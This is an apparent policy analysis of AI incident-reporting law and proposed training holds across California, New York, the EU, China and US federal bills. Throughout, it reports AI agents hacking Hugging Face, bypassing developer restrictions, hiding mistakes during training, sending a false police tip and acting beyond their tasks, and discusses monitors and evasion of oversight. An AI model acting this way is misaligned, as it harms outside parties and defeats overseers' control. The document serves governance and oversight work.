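The Californian and European rules both have gaps in how they cover patterns of events. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison of the two in which Gomez and colleagues found no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. The hacking attempts that Transluce found against public data providers illustrate the second gap. Each attempt apparently failed,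 so none would be reportable for its harm, but a run of them over four weeks is more worrying than any single attempt.

Article 14 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI requires providers to stop illegal output and report it. A separate set of rules on synthetic media requires providers to keep records and report illegal or harmful content to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. These duties are broad in that a single unlawful output can trigger them, even if no one is injured. But they concern what a service produces and what its users do with it, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Article 14 is not directly tied to catastrophic risks or frontier safety.

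Few other countries place binding duties on developers. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were binding law. Reporting duties there fall on the companies that deploy or buy AI systems, and the reports mostly go through channels that governments set up for other purposes.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Other terms |
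|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident: three kinds require actual harm, the fourth requires deception of the developer and increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | Exempt from public-records requests; penalty up to $1 million per violation |
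| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | Exempt from public-records requests; penalty up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (probably from 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Emergency management agency and attorney general; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | Exempt from public-records requests |
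| EU, AI Act Article 55 and Code of Practice | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution; sharing outside the EU under confidentiality agreements |
| China, Interim Measures Article 14 | Unlawful generated content or misuse by users | Prompt action, with no number of days in the institute's summary | Relevant authorities | Provider must also remove the content and, where necessary, retrain or adjust the model |

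### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The attack is a useful case for applying these rules because it was serious and much about it is public. California's three kinds of incident that require harm don't apply, because nobody died or was injured and the financial damage was limited.

The remaining clause covers deception. Arnold and Llerena went through its elements shortly after the attack and concluded that it "arguably" did not apply. The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete their tasks with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving the developer. But they may have just used every available means of solving the task, and the public record at the time didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, since it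 was testing the models' hacking skills in a closed environment and had not designed the test to bring out deception. Arnold and Llerena consider the link to catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. Autonomous hacking increases the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI, and this attack fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

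Facts that came out in August somewhat strengthen the case for reporting. The agents went back to using an internal service as a message board four days after OpenAI had rebuilt it, which suggests that getting past the developer's controls was more than a single lapse. This doesn't prove that they concealed anything. The argument for catastrophic risk is also stronger than the small losses suggest. The statute lists the kinds of conduct that can lead to catastrophe, and the attack combined two of them, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control. On this reading, the models engaged in the dangerous conduct, but not on a catastrophic scale. A cautious company would have filed a report on that basis, but a court could easily side with a company that hadn't.

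If the attack was reportable, OpenAI had to file in California by 4 August, counting from 20 July, when it linked its agents to the intrusion. It published the finding on 21 July, but a public post is not a report to the Office of Emergency Services. Had the New York and Illinois laws been in force, their 72-hour deadlines would have expired on 23 July. Those laws use the same definition, so the same dispute over whether the attack was reportable would have arisen.

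*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 a year after it passed, describes the law as a way to learn about AI risks so that later policies can be better informed. It concludes that California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. That conclusion is hard to dispute, since the best-known AI incident of the year was arguably not reportable.

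In Europe, OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, though it may not have been required to. Fischer and Presta point out that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack, because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines do include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

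OpenAI's signature on the Code weakens its position, since the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the example Kodama and Chen mention is the theft of a model's weights, so OpenAI could argue that the deadline covers attacks on a developer's own models and systems, not attacks by its models on another company. It might also point to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Only one of the two models in the attack was unreleased (the other was GPT-5.6 Sol), so this argument would cover only part of the event. California's definition is based on training compute, so it doesn't raise this problem.

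The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which became public in mid-October. Fischer and Presta, writing at the end of November, described no later step. The AI Office may have to settle the definition first, because an incomplete report breaches Article 55 only if the article required a report. Timing could also matter, because the attack took place a few weeks before the Commission's enforcement began, although any duty to send updates on an unresolved incident would have continued beyond that date.

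The Chinese measures fit the case least well, because nobody misused a service and the harm came from what the agents did to another company's computers, not from unlawful content. The measures would probably fit just as poorly if a Chinese developer's agents broke into another company during an internal test.

### The federal demand to disclose

No US federal statute fills the gaps in the state laws. CNA reported in an explainer on 16 September 2026 that developers had no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Some older rules apply in particular circumstances. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can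 act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. Misbehaviour in a test that exposes no personal data and has no effect on investors could fall outside all of these rules.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force went further on 9 October, when it demanded that companies disclose such incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, cites an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But the statement set no penalties, and its legal basis is doubtful. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts, which suggests that the task force asserted a duty Congress has not created.

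The demand may still influence companies that want the administration's goodwill. But to comply, a company would need to know which events count, whom to tell and what to include. The administration has assigned the reporting process to an official, Emil Michael, who could answer some of these questions. Guidance that three agencies published on 16 October helps define an incident, but it is voluntary.

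Congress could pass the missing law. Rep. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports to the Department of Commerce within seven days and notice to Congress within 48 hours. CNA also describes legislation that would make companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. That requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, without any argument over whether it involved deception or caused a billion dollars of damage. Senators are also considering letting the commerce secretary seek evidence that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

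### Whether a developer has to wait for a reply

No rule in force or enacted requires a developer to wait for a response to its report before continuing or resuming work. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but SB 53 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require a reply. New York and Illinois have the same duty to review. The European Code requires more reports as an investigation proceeds, but the terms that Kodama and Chen set out include no pause while the AI Office reads the reports. In China, the provider must stop the unlawful output without waiting for a reply, and can then decide for itself when the problem is fixed.

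New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's owners and contacts rather than incidents, so a developer could continue training after a grave incident as long as its statement and payments were up to date.

SB 53 could indirectly produce a hold on training through the safety framework that each large developer must publish. The framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and breaking it carries the same penalty as failing to report. If a company promised to suspend training until the state had replied, the attorney general could enforce that promise. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious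 incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so the law at least requires them to put their procedures in writing. But each company chooses its own promises and can weaken them later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Federal guidance could also indirectly make a pause after an incident enforceable. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead, but it violates California law if it falls short of the federal standards. If the document also recommended a pause, that voluntary recommendation could become enforceable. But a developer that didn't want to pause could keep to California's 15-day reporting rule.

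## Choosing which anomalies must be reported

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of an incident that did not clearly cover any known breakout by an AI agent in 2026. Legislators who want such events reported need a different trigger. They can require a report when a model does harm, behaves in a way the rule lists, or crosses a boundary set by its operator, or when an event weakens the developer's own argument that the model is safe.

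A harm trigger is the easiest to check, because someone outside the company has usually been harmed and can report it. With a low enough threshold, it would have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, which left another company dealing with an intrusion. It would have missed the failed attempts to hack three public data providers in May and June, even though an agent that tries to hack a provider and fails is behaving no better than one that succeeds. A harm trigger is also a poor way to start a hold, because the hold would begin only after the first accident and could only prevent another.

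A rule can instead list behaviours that must be reported whatever their outcome, such as evading oversight or copying a model's weights. This would cover the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that left themselves instructions to conceal mistakes during training, although this harmed nobody. It would miss Anthropic's twenty visa applications, because few drafters would think to list submitting a form to the State Department. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value, and a list of behaviours would need such revision more than most rules.

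Lists also lead to disputes over what their terms cover. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes how the US road safety regulator failed to make clear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, replied in confusing language, or denied that the problems concerned safety. One manufacturer later issued a voluntary recall for the problems the regulator had identified. Whether an AI system's behaviour counts as "evasion" or "deception" is at least as open to dispute as whether a car has a defect.

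Under a boundary trigger, the developer must report when an agent exceeds a limit set by its operator. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place an order. If it places one, it has crossed the boundary, even if the purchase is a bargain. This trigger covers the visa applications, since the task was to fill in a practice page. It does not cover a chatbot that coaches a customer through an attack on a power grid, because the chatbot has not crossed a boundary and is doing what its user asked.

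The last kind of trigger depends on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes requiring developers to write a version of this, a "national security case", before releasing a frontier model to the public. The case might claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim would rest on narrower ones, for example that the model can't help a technical user with no security expertise to find and exploit software flaws. The narrower claims would rest on test results, such as an experiment in which novices did no better with the model than without it. The developer would have 24 hours to report any event that "weakens a claim" in the case. If it discovered that its model was helping someone attack an electricity substation, it would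 have to report this because it had claimed that the model could not give such help.

This trigger is attractive because the developer does much of the thinking in advance. The OECD's definition of a serious hazard covers events that "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. An employee who learns at night that someone is about to use the company's model against a water treatment plant may have no water engineer to ask whether serious harm is plausible. The employee can more easily look up whether the company said its model couldn't help with such an attack.

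But the proposal covers only models that are already public, so it would miss the concealed mistakes in GPT-5.6 Sol's training. It also rewards developers for claiming as little as possible, because later events can weaken any claim they make. The proposed remedy is for the agency to review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as the absence of unacceptable cyber risk. A novice's use of the model to write malware would then have to be reported even if the case never mentioned malware. This helps, but almost any bad event weakens a broad claim slightly, and the proposal doesn't say how much weakening should trigger a report, so the employee on the night shift would face much the same judgement as before.

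The table applies the four triggers to the same events. The substation case is hypothetical.

| Event | Harm done | Listed behaviour | Boundary crossed | Safety case weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes, if the bar is low | Yes, if the list includes hacking | Yes | Yes, if a case covers hacking by the model itself |
| Failed attempts on data providers | No | Yes, if the list includes attempts | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
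| Visa applications | No | No | Yes | Only if a case covers internal tests |
| Concealed mistakes in training | No | Yes | Probably, since hiding mistakes undermines oversight | No, because the model was not yet public |
| Chatbot coaches an attack on a substation | Only if the attack does damage | Only if the list includes such help | No | Yes |

A boundary trigger covers the most cases for models in training and testing, where most of the problems of 2026 arose, and it requires neither an injury nor proof of motive. A safety-case trigger works better for released models, where the danger often comes from malicious users. A legislature could use both and keep a harm trigger as a backstop for unforeseen events.

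### What the federal guidance calls a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary guidance of 16 October, has the most careful official wording of a boundary trigger. It uses the term "SI" (super intelligence), which is the Trump administration's name for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

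In an *SI control incident*, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep oversight. These limits and safeguards may be explicit or implicit, and an agent may breach them during development, testing or use. The actions need not involve hacking. Examples include moving physical equipment, contacting outsiders and making payments, all without authorisation.

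An *SI control near-miss* is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

The word "implicit" matters because a rule limited to explicit policies might have excluded the false murder tip. Anthropic's instructions to the model that sent it did not forbid submitting forms. An operator could also have avoided reports by giving its agents vague instructions. Under the agencies' wording, the operator must also count limits that anyone would have understood from the task.

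The word "significant" is a weaker part of the definition. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. That is reasonable in voluntary guidance, but a mandatory rule that copied it would let each developer decide how severe its own incidents must be before it reports them.

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by a prompt injection, as when an attacker hides text on a web page telling any agent that reads it to forward its company's files. It also excludes actions caused by a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model.

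The footnote that excludes these cases gives no reason, but the next one suggests one. An AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that an attacker has hijacked is a target, and established practice for cyberattacks already deals with those. A hijacked agent also shows only that its defences against manipulation are weak, while an agent that leaves its task unprompted shows something about how its developer trained it or set up the work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* adds that details of a security weakness can help attackers, whereas developers need the details of a safety hazard to learn from it, which is another reason to keep the two apart.

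The exclusion would cause more trouble in a mandatory rule. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. A company that loses its files suffers the same harm regardless of who instructed the agent. The developer may not know in the first days whether its agent was following a planted instruction, and would have a reason to conclude that it was.

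A similar exception failed in US data breach law. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then did not report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole, according to research cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. A mandatory rule on AI could avoid the problem by requiring a first report whatever the apparent cause, and leaving the cause to the fuller report that follows.

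### Whether to collect near misses

The same work's framework for designing a reporting system consists of seven choices:

- whether the goal is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether the system covers safety, security or rights
- how far a risk must have developed before it is reportable
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
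- whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, publishing it, carrying out an audit or taking regulatory action

The choices constrain one another. For example, a reporting system meant for learning will get few voluntary reports if they go to an agency that fines the people who file them.

The framework divides the development of a risk into four stages, illustrated here with the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. A *hazard* is a dangerous condition in a system, such as a test machine mistakenly left connected to the internet. It becomes a *situation* when the system comes into contact with the outside world, as when an agent with a hacking task starts work on that machine. It would have been a *near miss* if the agent had probed a real company and given up. The successful break-ins were *harm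 events*.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* argues that near misses should be reported, mainly because they outnumber harmful events. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18 percent caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. A system that collects only reports of serious harm therefore misses most of the incidents that could have given warning. There is also some evidence that reducing near misses reduces harm.

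It is unknown whether the proportions are similar for AI. Hospital errors come from many people making different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake in a day. This could produce an enormous number of near misses with a single cause. The first few reports would then be very useful, and the rest would add almost nothing.

Other hazardous industries must report failed barriers. In 2024 a US nuclear operator notified its regulator because a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor core would melt. Genetic engineering laboratories must report an organism's escape from containment even if nobody came close to falling ill. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* uses both cases to support reporting before any harm occurs. The cases support a boundary trigger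 particularly well, since both duties apply when containment fails.

The objection to requiring reports of near misses also rests on their number. If there were 300 near misses for each harmful event, an authority that expected ten reports of harm a year would also receive 3,000 reports of near misses. Partly for this reason, the Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. It also warns that vague definitions would lead companies to report inconsistently, and it wants definitions of incidents tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm.

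In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements in safety and security at these companies. But as of May 2026, sharing was still a pilot among members, and the Forum was only exploring how to include governments. If a law left the reporting of near misses to this arrangement, the authority would hear of none of them. Even a voluntary channel that included the authority might not attract many companies. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined a confidential scheme for reporting close calls on US railways.

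The harm categories the Forum prefers would also make it optional to report the visa applications and the failed hacking attempts, since these would be near misses at most. But in 2026, near misses would have included some of the clearest evidence that agents were leaving their tasks.

Still, the Forum is right about the volume of reports, and few governments are ready for it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The sensible compromise is probably to require individual reports of crossed boundaries and the most serious near misses, and periodic counts of the rest.

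### False alarms

False alarms could overwhelm an authority even if near misses did not. A near miss is a real event that people can learn from, whereas a false alarm is a flagged run in which nothing went wrong. Dangerous behaviour is rare compared with the number of runs, so even a small error rate on harmless runs produces many false alarms.

As an invented example, suppose that a developer's agents complete a million runs, ten of which contain a dangerous deviation. An automated monitor catches 90 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. Staff then check the flags and dismiss 95 percent of the false ones, but they also mistakenly dismiss one of the real ones.

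| Stage | Dangerous runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | About 1,000 | About 1,009 |
| Reported after checking | 8 | About 50 | About 58 |

Fewer than one in a hundred flags from this seemingly excellent monitor are real. After a person checks the flags, about one report in seven is real, and a small office could read all 58. However, two of the ten dangerous runs never reach the authority, and they may not be the mildest. The monitor misses one, and the reviewer dismisses the other.

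The totals grow with use. At the rates in the example, the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for past incidents would yield about 28,000 reports. The first scan in that search flagged 1.9 percent of the transcripts, about nineteen times the 0.1 percent that the imaginary monitor flags. The comparison is rough, because the scan only chose transcripts for closer examination. But it suggests that 0.1 percent is not an especially pessimistic assumption, and that most of the sorting has to happen before anyone files a report.

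If the rule also imposes a hold, starting it at every flag would interrupt the developer about a thousand times to catch nine dangerous runs. It would be better to start the hold once a person has confirmed that the agent left its task. The rule would then need a deadline for checking flags, because a developer could otherwise postpone both the report and the hold by leaving flags unread. The authority could also inspect a random sample of dismissed flags, since otherwise it would have to take the developer's word that they were harmless.

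### Seeing the event at all

A duty to report known anomalies works only as well as the developer's monitoring. Suppose two companies each have ten dangerous runs, and one company's monitor catches nine while the other's catches two. If both report everything they find, the company with the worse monitor will look safer and do less paperwork, which gives companies a reason to monitor less thoroughly.

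Conventional monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may not capture unauthorised actions by AI agents. This was one of the gaps identified at a May 2026 NIST workshop on managing AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. An agent that uses a legitimate account to do something outside its task can look like any other user.

The October guidance therefore asks developers to monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, according to National Law Review. TechRadar's contributor objects that this leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Records of their use are valuable because the agent doesn't write them. The guidance also recommends that people verify the key facts of an incident and that models from a different family cross-check them. Such checks would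 be a useful safeguard for searches like Anthropic's, in which a Claude model assessed the behaviour of other Claude models.

A mandatory rule could set a minimum standard of monitoring and require developers to report serious monitor failures even when no anomaly has been found. Otherwise, a developer whose monitor was off for a month could truthfully say that it had discovered nothing. The federal guidance partly addresses this. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes its call for policies on shutting agents down when monitors fail or someone tampers with them. A harm trigger depends less on the developer's monitoring because victims can report harm themselves, but only if they notice it, and the two organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had not.

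Even complete reports of failures are hard to interpret without a count of the cases that the controls stopped. Suppose two developers each report three escapes by agents. At the first, agents tried to escape three times and nothing stopped them. At the second, they tried 300 times and the controls stopped 297. The first developer has a fairly well-behaved model but useless controls, while the second has strong controls but a model that badly needs more work. An authority that knew only about the escapes would treat the two developers alike, and would probably set the wrong conditions for at least one of them. It would also need the total number of runs, because three attempts in a hundred runs are much more worrying than three in a million.

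Developers could produce such counts from records the guidance already recommends keeping. National Law Review lists rejected actions and tool calls among the evidence to preserve for an investigation, and a rejected action is often an attempt that a control stopped. Eurasia Review proposes that every near-miss record state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it and what effects followed. If companies used the same headings, an authority could add up their cases and compare them.

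The public record is a poor guide to how often controls work. TechRadar's contributor says that four leading developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October, and puts the likely number at more than 80. About half reached an outside party. Developers probably seldom publish the attempts they stop, and outsiders cannot find them, so that share would overstate how often controls fail. Regular counts would help settle the matter if developers also reported changes to their monitoring, because a sudden rise in contained attempts could mean either that a new model behaves worse or that the company has installed a better monitor.

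## Making developers wait for acknowledgement

A developer that reports an anomaly on time can carry on working before anyone has read its report. A hold prevents this by stopping part of the developer's work until an official has assessed the report. Medicine, virus research, nuclear power and spaceflight have holds of various kinds. No AI rule in force requires a developer to wait for an answer, so the details of how a hold would work for AI have to come from proposals, voluntary guidance and developers' own pauses.

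### From detection to the final report

A hold has nine steps: detection, freezing the affected work, preserving evidence, a first report, receipt, triage, acknowledgement, restart and a final report. The developer carries out the first four alone, because nobody else knows about the anomaly yet. The false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 shows what each step would involve.

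Detection ends when a person confirms that a flag or complaint is real. In the Philadelphia case this took 72 days, and no hold could have applied to the model during that time. The wait can be as long when the victim is a government. TechRadar reports that OpenAI told Australia about its agents' breach 84 days after it happened. Whoever confirms the event should be able to start the hold without asking the manager whose project it will delay. OpenAI staff raised concerns before the attack on Hugging Face, but escalating them achieved too little.

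The developer's engineers then freeze the affected work, but they can easily freeze too little. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that isolating the computer an agent runs on may not stop it, because it may have access to several tools and online services. The engineers also need to revoke any passwords and access tokens the agent has obtained. In Philadelphia they would have had to look for other copies of the model working on similar tasks.

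Evidence is most at risk when engineers hurry to repair a system. AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, so nobody can count on reproducing an incident later. In guidance published in October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA therefore ask operators to keep the model's weights, intermediate versions and test environment, along with logs that outsiders can trust, as far as an investigation needs them. National Law Review advises companies to run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to keep them privileged. That is sound advice for a company expecting a lawsuit, but it could keep the best analysis from the authority. A rule would have to give officials the underlying records even if the lawyers' analysis is privileged.

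A named officer of the company should make the first report, and it should separate what the model did from why it did it. For example, Anthropic could have written on 29 September that a model had sent a false tip through a public form on 18 July and that the company was still looking for the cause. A report can fail by understating the event or by reaching the wrong person, as OpenAI's email to a public inbox in Australia may have done.

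A computer can issue a receipt, since this requires no judgement. The receipt matters because its time stamp starts the authority's own deadline. A developer could try to start that deadline with a nearly empty report, and a busy authority could gain time by rejecting reports over trivial omissions. A short list of required facts, with one working day for the authority to object, would limit both problems.

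A duty officer at the authority triages the reports, deciding which need attention first. Ranking them by outcome would be wrong, because an agent can appear to have completed a task correctly when only the full record of its steps shows that it made a huge mistake on the way. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, made this point in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Philadelphia tip would have looked minor because a spam filter stopped it. Officials who use AI to read such records must also be careful, because the October guidance warns that a model's output may contain text designed to defeat the system monitoring it.

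A more senior official then acknowledges the report, with or without conditions, or asks for more information while the hold continues. In the Philadelphia case, a condition might bar the model from submitting forms on live websites. Conditions fail when nobody can check them, so each one should specify the evidence that will show whether the developer is complying.

The developer still decides whether to restart. The October guidance sets demanding checks for this step. It says operators should rebuild the model and its software from verified copies, and confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, and record the decision and the risk they are accepting. Senior leadership makes the decision, according to The Vanguard USA. Under a hold, the developer would still run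 these checks but would have to wait for the authority's acknowledgement before deciding.

Restarts can fail even after repairs, as OpenAI found when its agents went back to using a rebuilt service as a message board. Retraining creates a less visible problem, because training a model on examples of its own misconduct may reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it better. The guidance asks developers to design their recovery so that neither happens.

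The final report explains the cause and records what the developer changed. The developer is already back at work when it writes this report, so it has little reason to hurry. The authority could keep one condition, such as the ban on live websites, in force until the report arrives.

### How much work to freeze

A hold could apply to one run, one model or every escalation at the company. Holding a single run causes little disruption, but another copy of the model can do the same thing the next day. A company-wide hold could delay an unrelated product over a minor error, such as an agent filling in the wrong form, and would give staff an obvious reason not to recognise the next anomaly.

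The freeze should probably start with the model and any versions derived from it. The developer could not train them further, give them new permissions or release them more widely, but its engineers could still study them. The authority could extend the freeze if the cause turned out to lie elsewhere. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, for example, freezing one Claude model would have left others running on the same wrongly connected test machines.

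Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a much wider freeze in 2023. Their trigger was a failed test for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, and not an anomaly in a model's conduct. The scheme has five steps:

- Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
- If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
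- Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar work.
- The developer contains the model, investigates it and adds safeguards.
- Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that started the pause.

Much depends on which models count as "similar", which Alaga and Schuett leave open. They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who permits the restart. Each developer decides for itself if the scheme relies on public pressure alone, and the developers decide together if they have a contract. In the third version a shared auditor decides, and they found this one particularly promising because it seemed both useful and realistic. In the last version the law requires the pause, and a regulator decides with advice from the auditor. This goes further than acknowledgement, because the regulator has to approve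 the restart.

Something like the scheme's third step happened in July 2026 without any agreement. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to stop its cybersecurity evaluations a day before it found the break-ins by its own models. This is a good argument for passing reports on quickly.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026. No law made either company wait for anyone, so each decided for itself when to resume. Anthropic's October ban on live internet access in its internal evaluations lasts until the company has confirmed that its safeguards work. A condition like this is better than a fixed end date, which can arrive before the repair is finished. But Anthropic also judges whether it has met the condition. A mandatory hold could use the same condition and have the authority review the evidence.

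### If the authority says nothing

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would let developers release a model if CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, missed its deadline for evaluating it. Even after finishing an evaluation, CAISI could not stop a release, because it could only recommend changes.

OpenAI's default covers pre-release evaluations, but a legislature could easily apply it to incident reports. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a missed deadline could instead bring a time-limited extension. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on the US aviation regulator, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests.

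Either default can be abused. If silence means permission, a developer gains by sending a long, confusing report that nobody can finish reading in time. If silence prolongs the hold, an official who fears blame may never sign anything, because the delay hurts the developer, not the official.

Making a developer wait longer is worthwhile when the chance that a timely reading of the report would lead the authority to object, multiplied by the harm that its objection would prevent, is greater than the cost of waiting. If another week costs a developer $20 million and the possible harm is $1 billion, waiting makes sense once the chance of a justified objection exceeds 2 percent. If the possible harm is $50 million, the chance must exceed 40 percent.

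This suggests different defaults for different events. The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from June, draws a useful distinction by covering cases where serious harm failed to occur "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer, such as a user's lack of skill. The police's spam filter stopped the Philadelphia tip and nothing at Anthropic did, so that was also a lucky escape, though the possible harm was smaller. If a report goes unacknowledged, the hold should continue after a lucky escape, but work could resume after one extension if the developer's own controls prevented the harm. In both cases, the overdue report should go automatically to a more senior official, so that somebody has to answer for the delay.

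### Time limits and the FRONTIER Act

A hold with no time limit gives the authority a veto it never has to justify. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would limit a similar power with deadlines and a hearing, though that power is only for emergencies.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would also create a federal duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Its definition of these incidents is wider than California's because it includes unauthorised access to a model's weights and "loss of control" even if nobody is hurt. The bill does not define loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, but a developer could argue that an agent that left its task and then stopped was never out of control.

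Under the emergency power in Section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer would get an expedited hearing, the government would carry the burden of proof, and the Secretary would have to withdraw the order once the risk had passed.

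Under the bill, a developer could report that it had lost control of a model and resume training it the next day, unless the Secretary found that a catastrophe was impending. The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is as high as that in California's law, at mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The early-warning system is also narrow. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a licensed verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But only "very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must retain such an organisation.

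An ordinary hold needs a shorter time limit than an emergency order because it starts automatically, without a finding against the developer. A legislature might allow 30 days and one extension, after which the authority would have to issue a reasoned order or let the work resume. Appeals would need to go to a technical panel that can decide within days, since a court ruling after several months would come too late. The hold would have to continue during the appeal, because otherwise developers would appeal just to lift it.

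The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September the bill's sponsor, Rep. Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing and thought Congress could combine the bill with related ones for a December vote.

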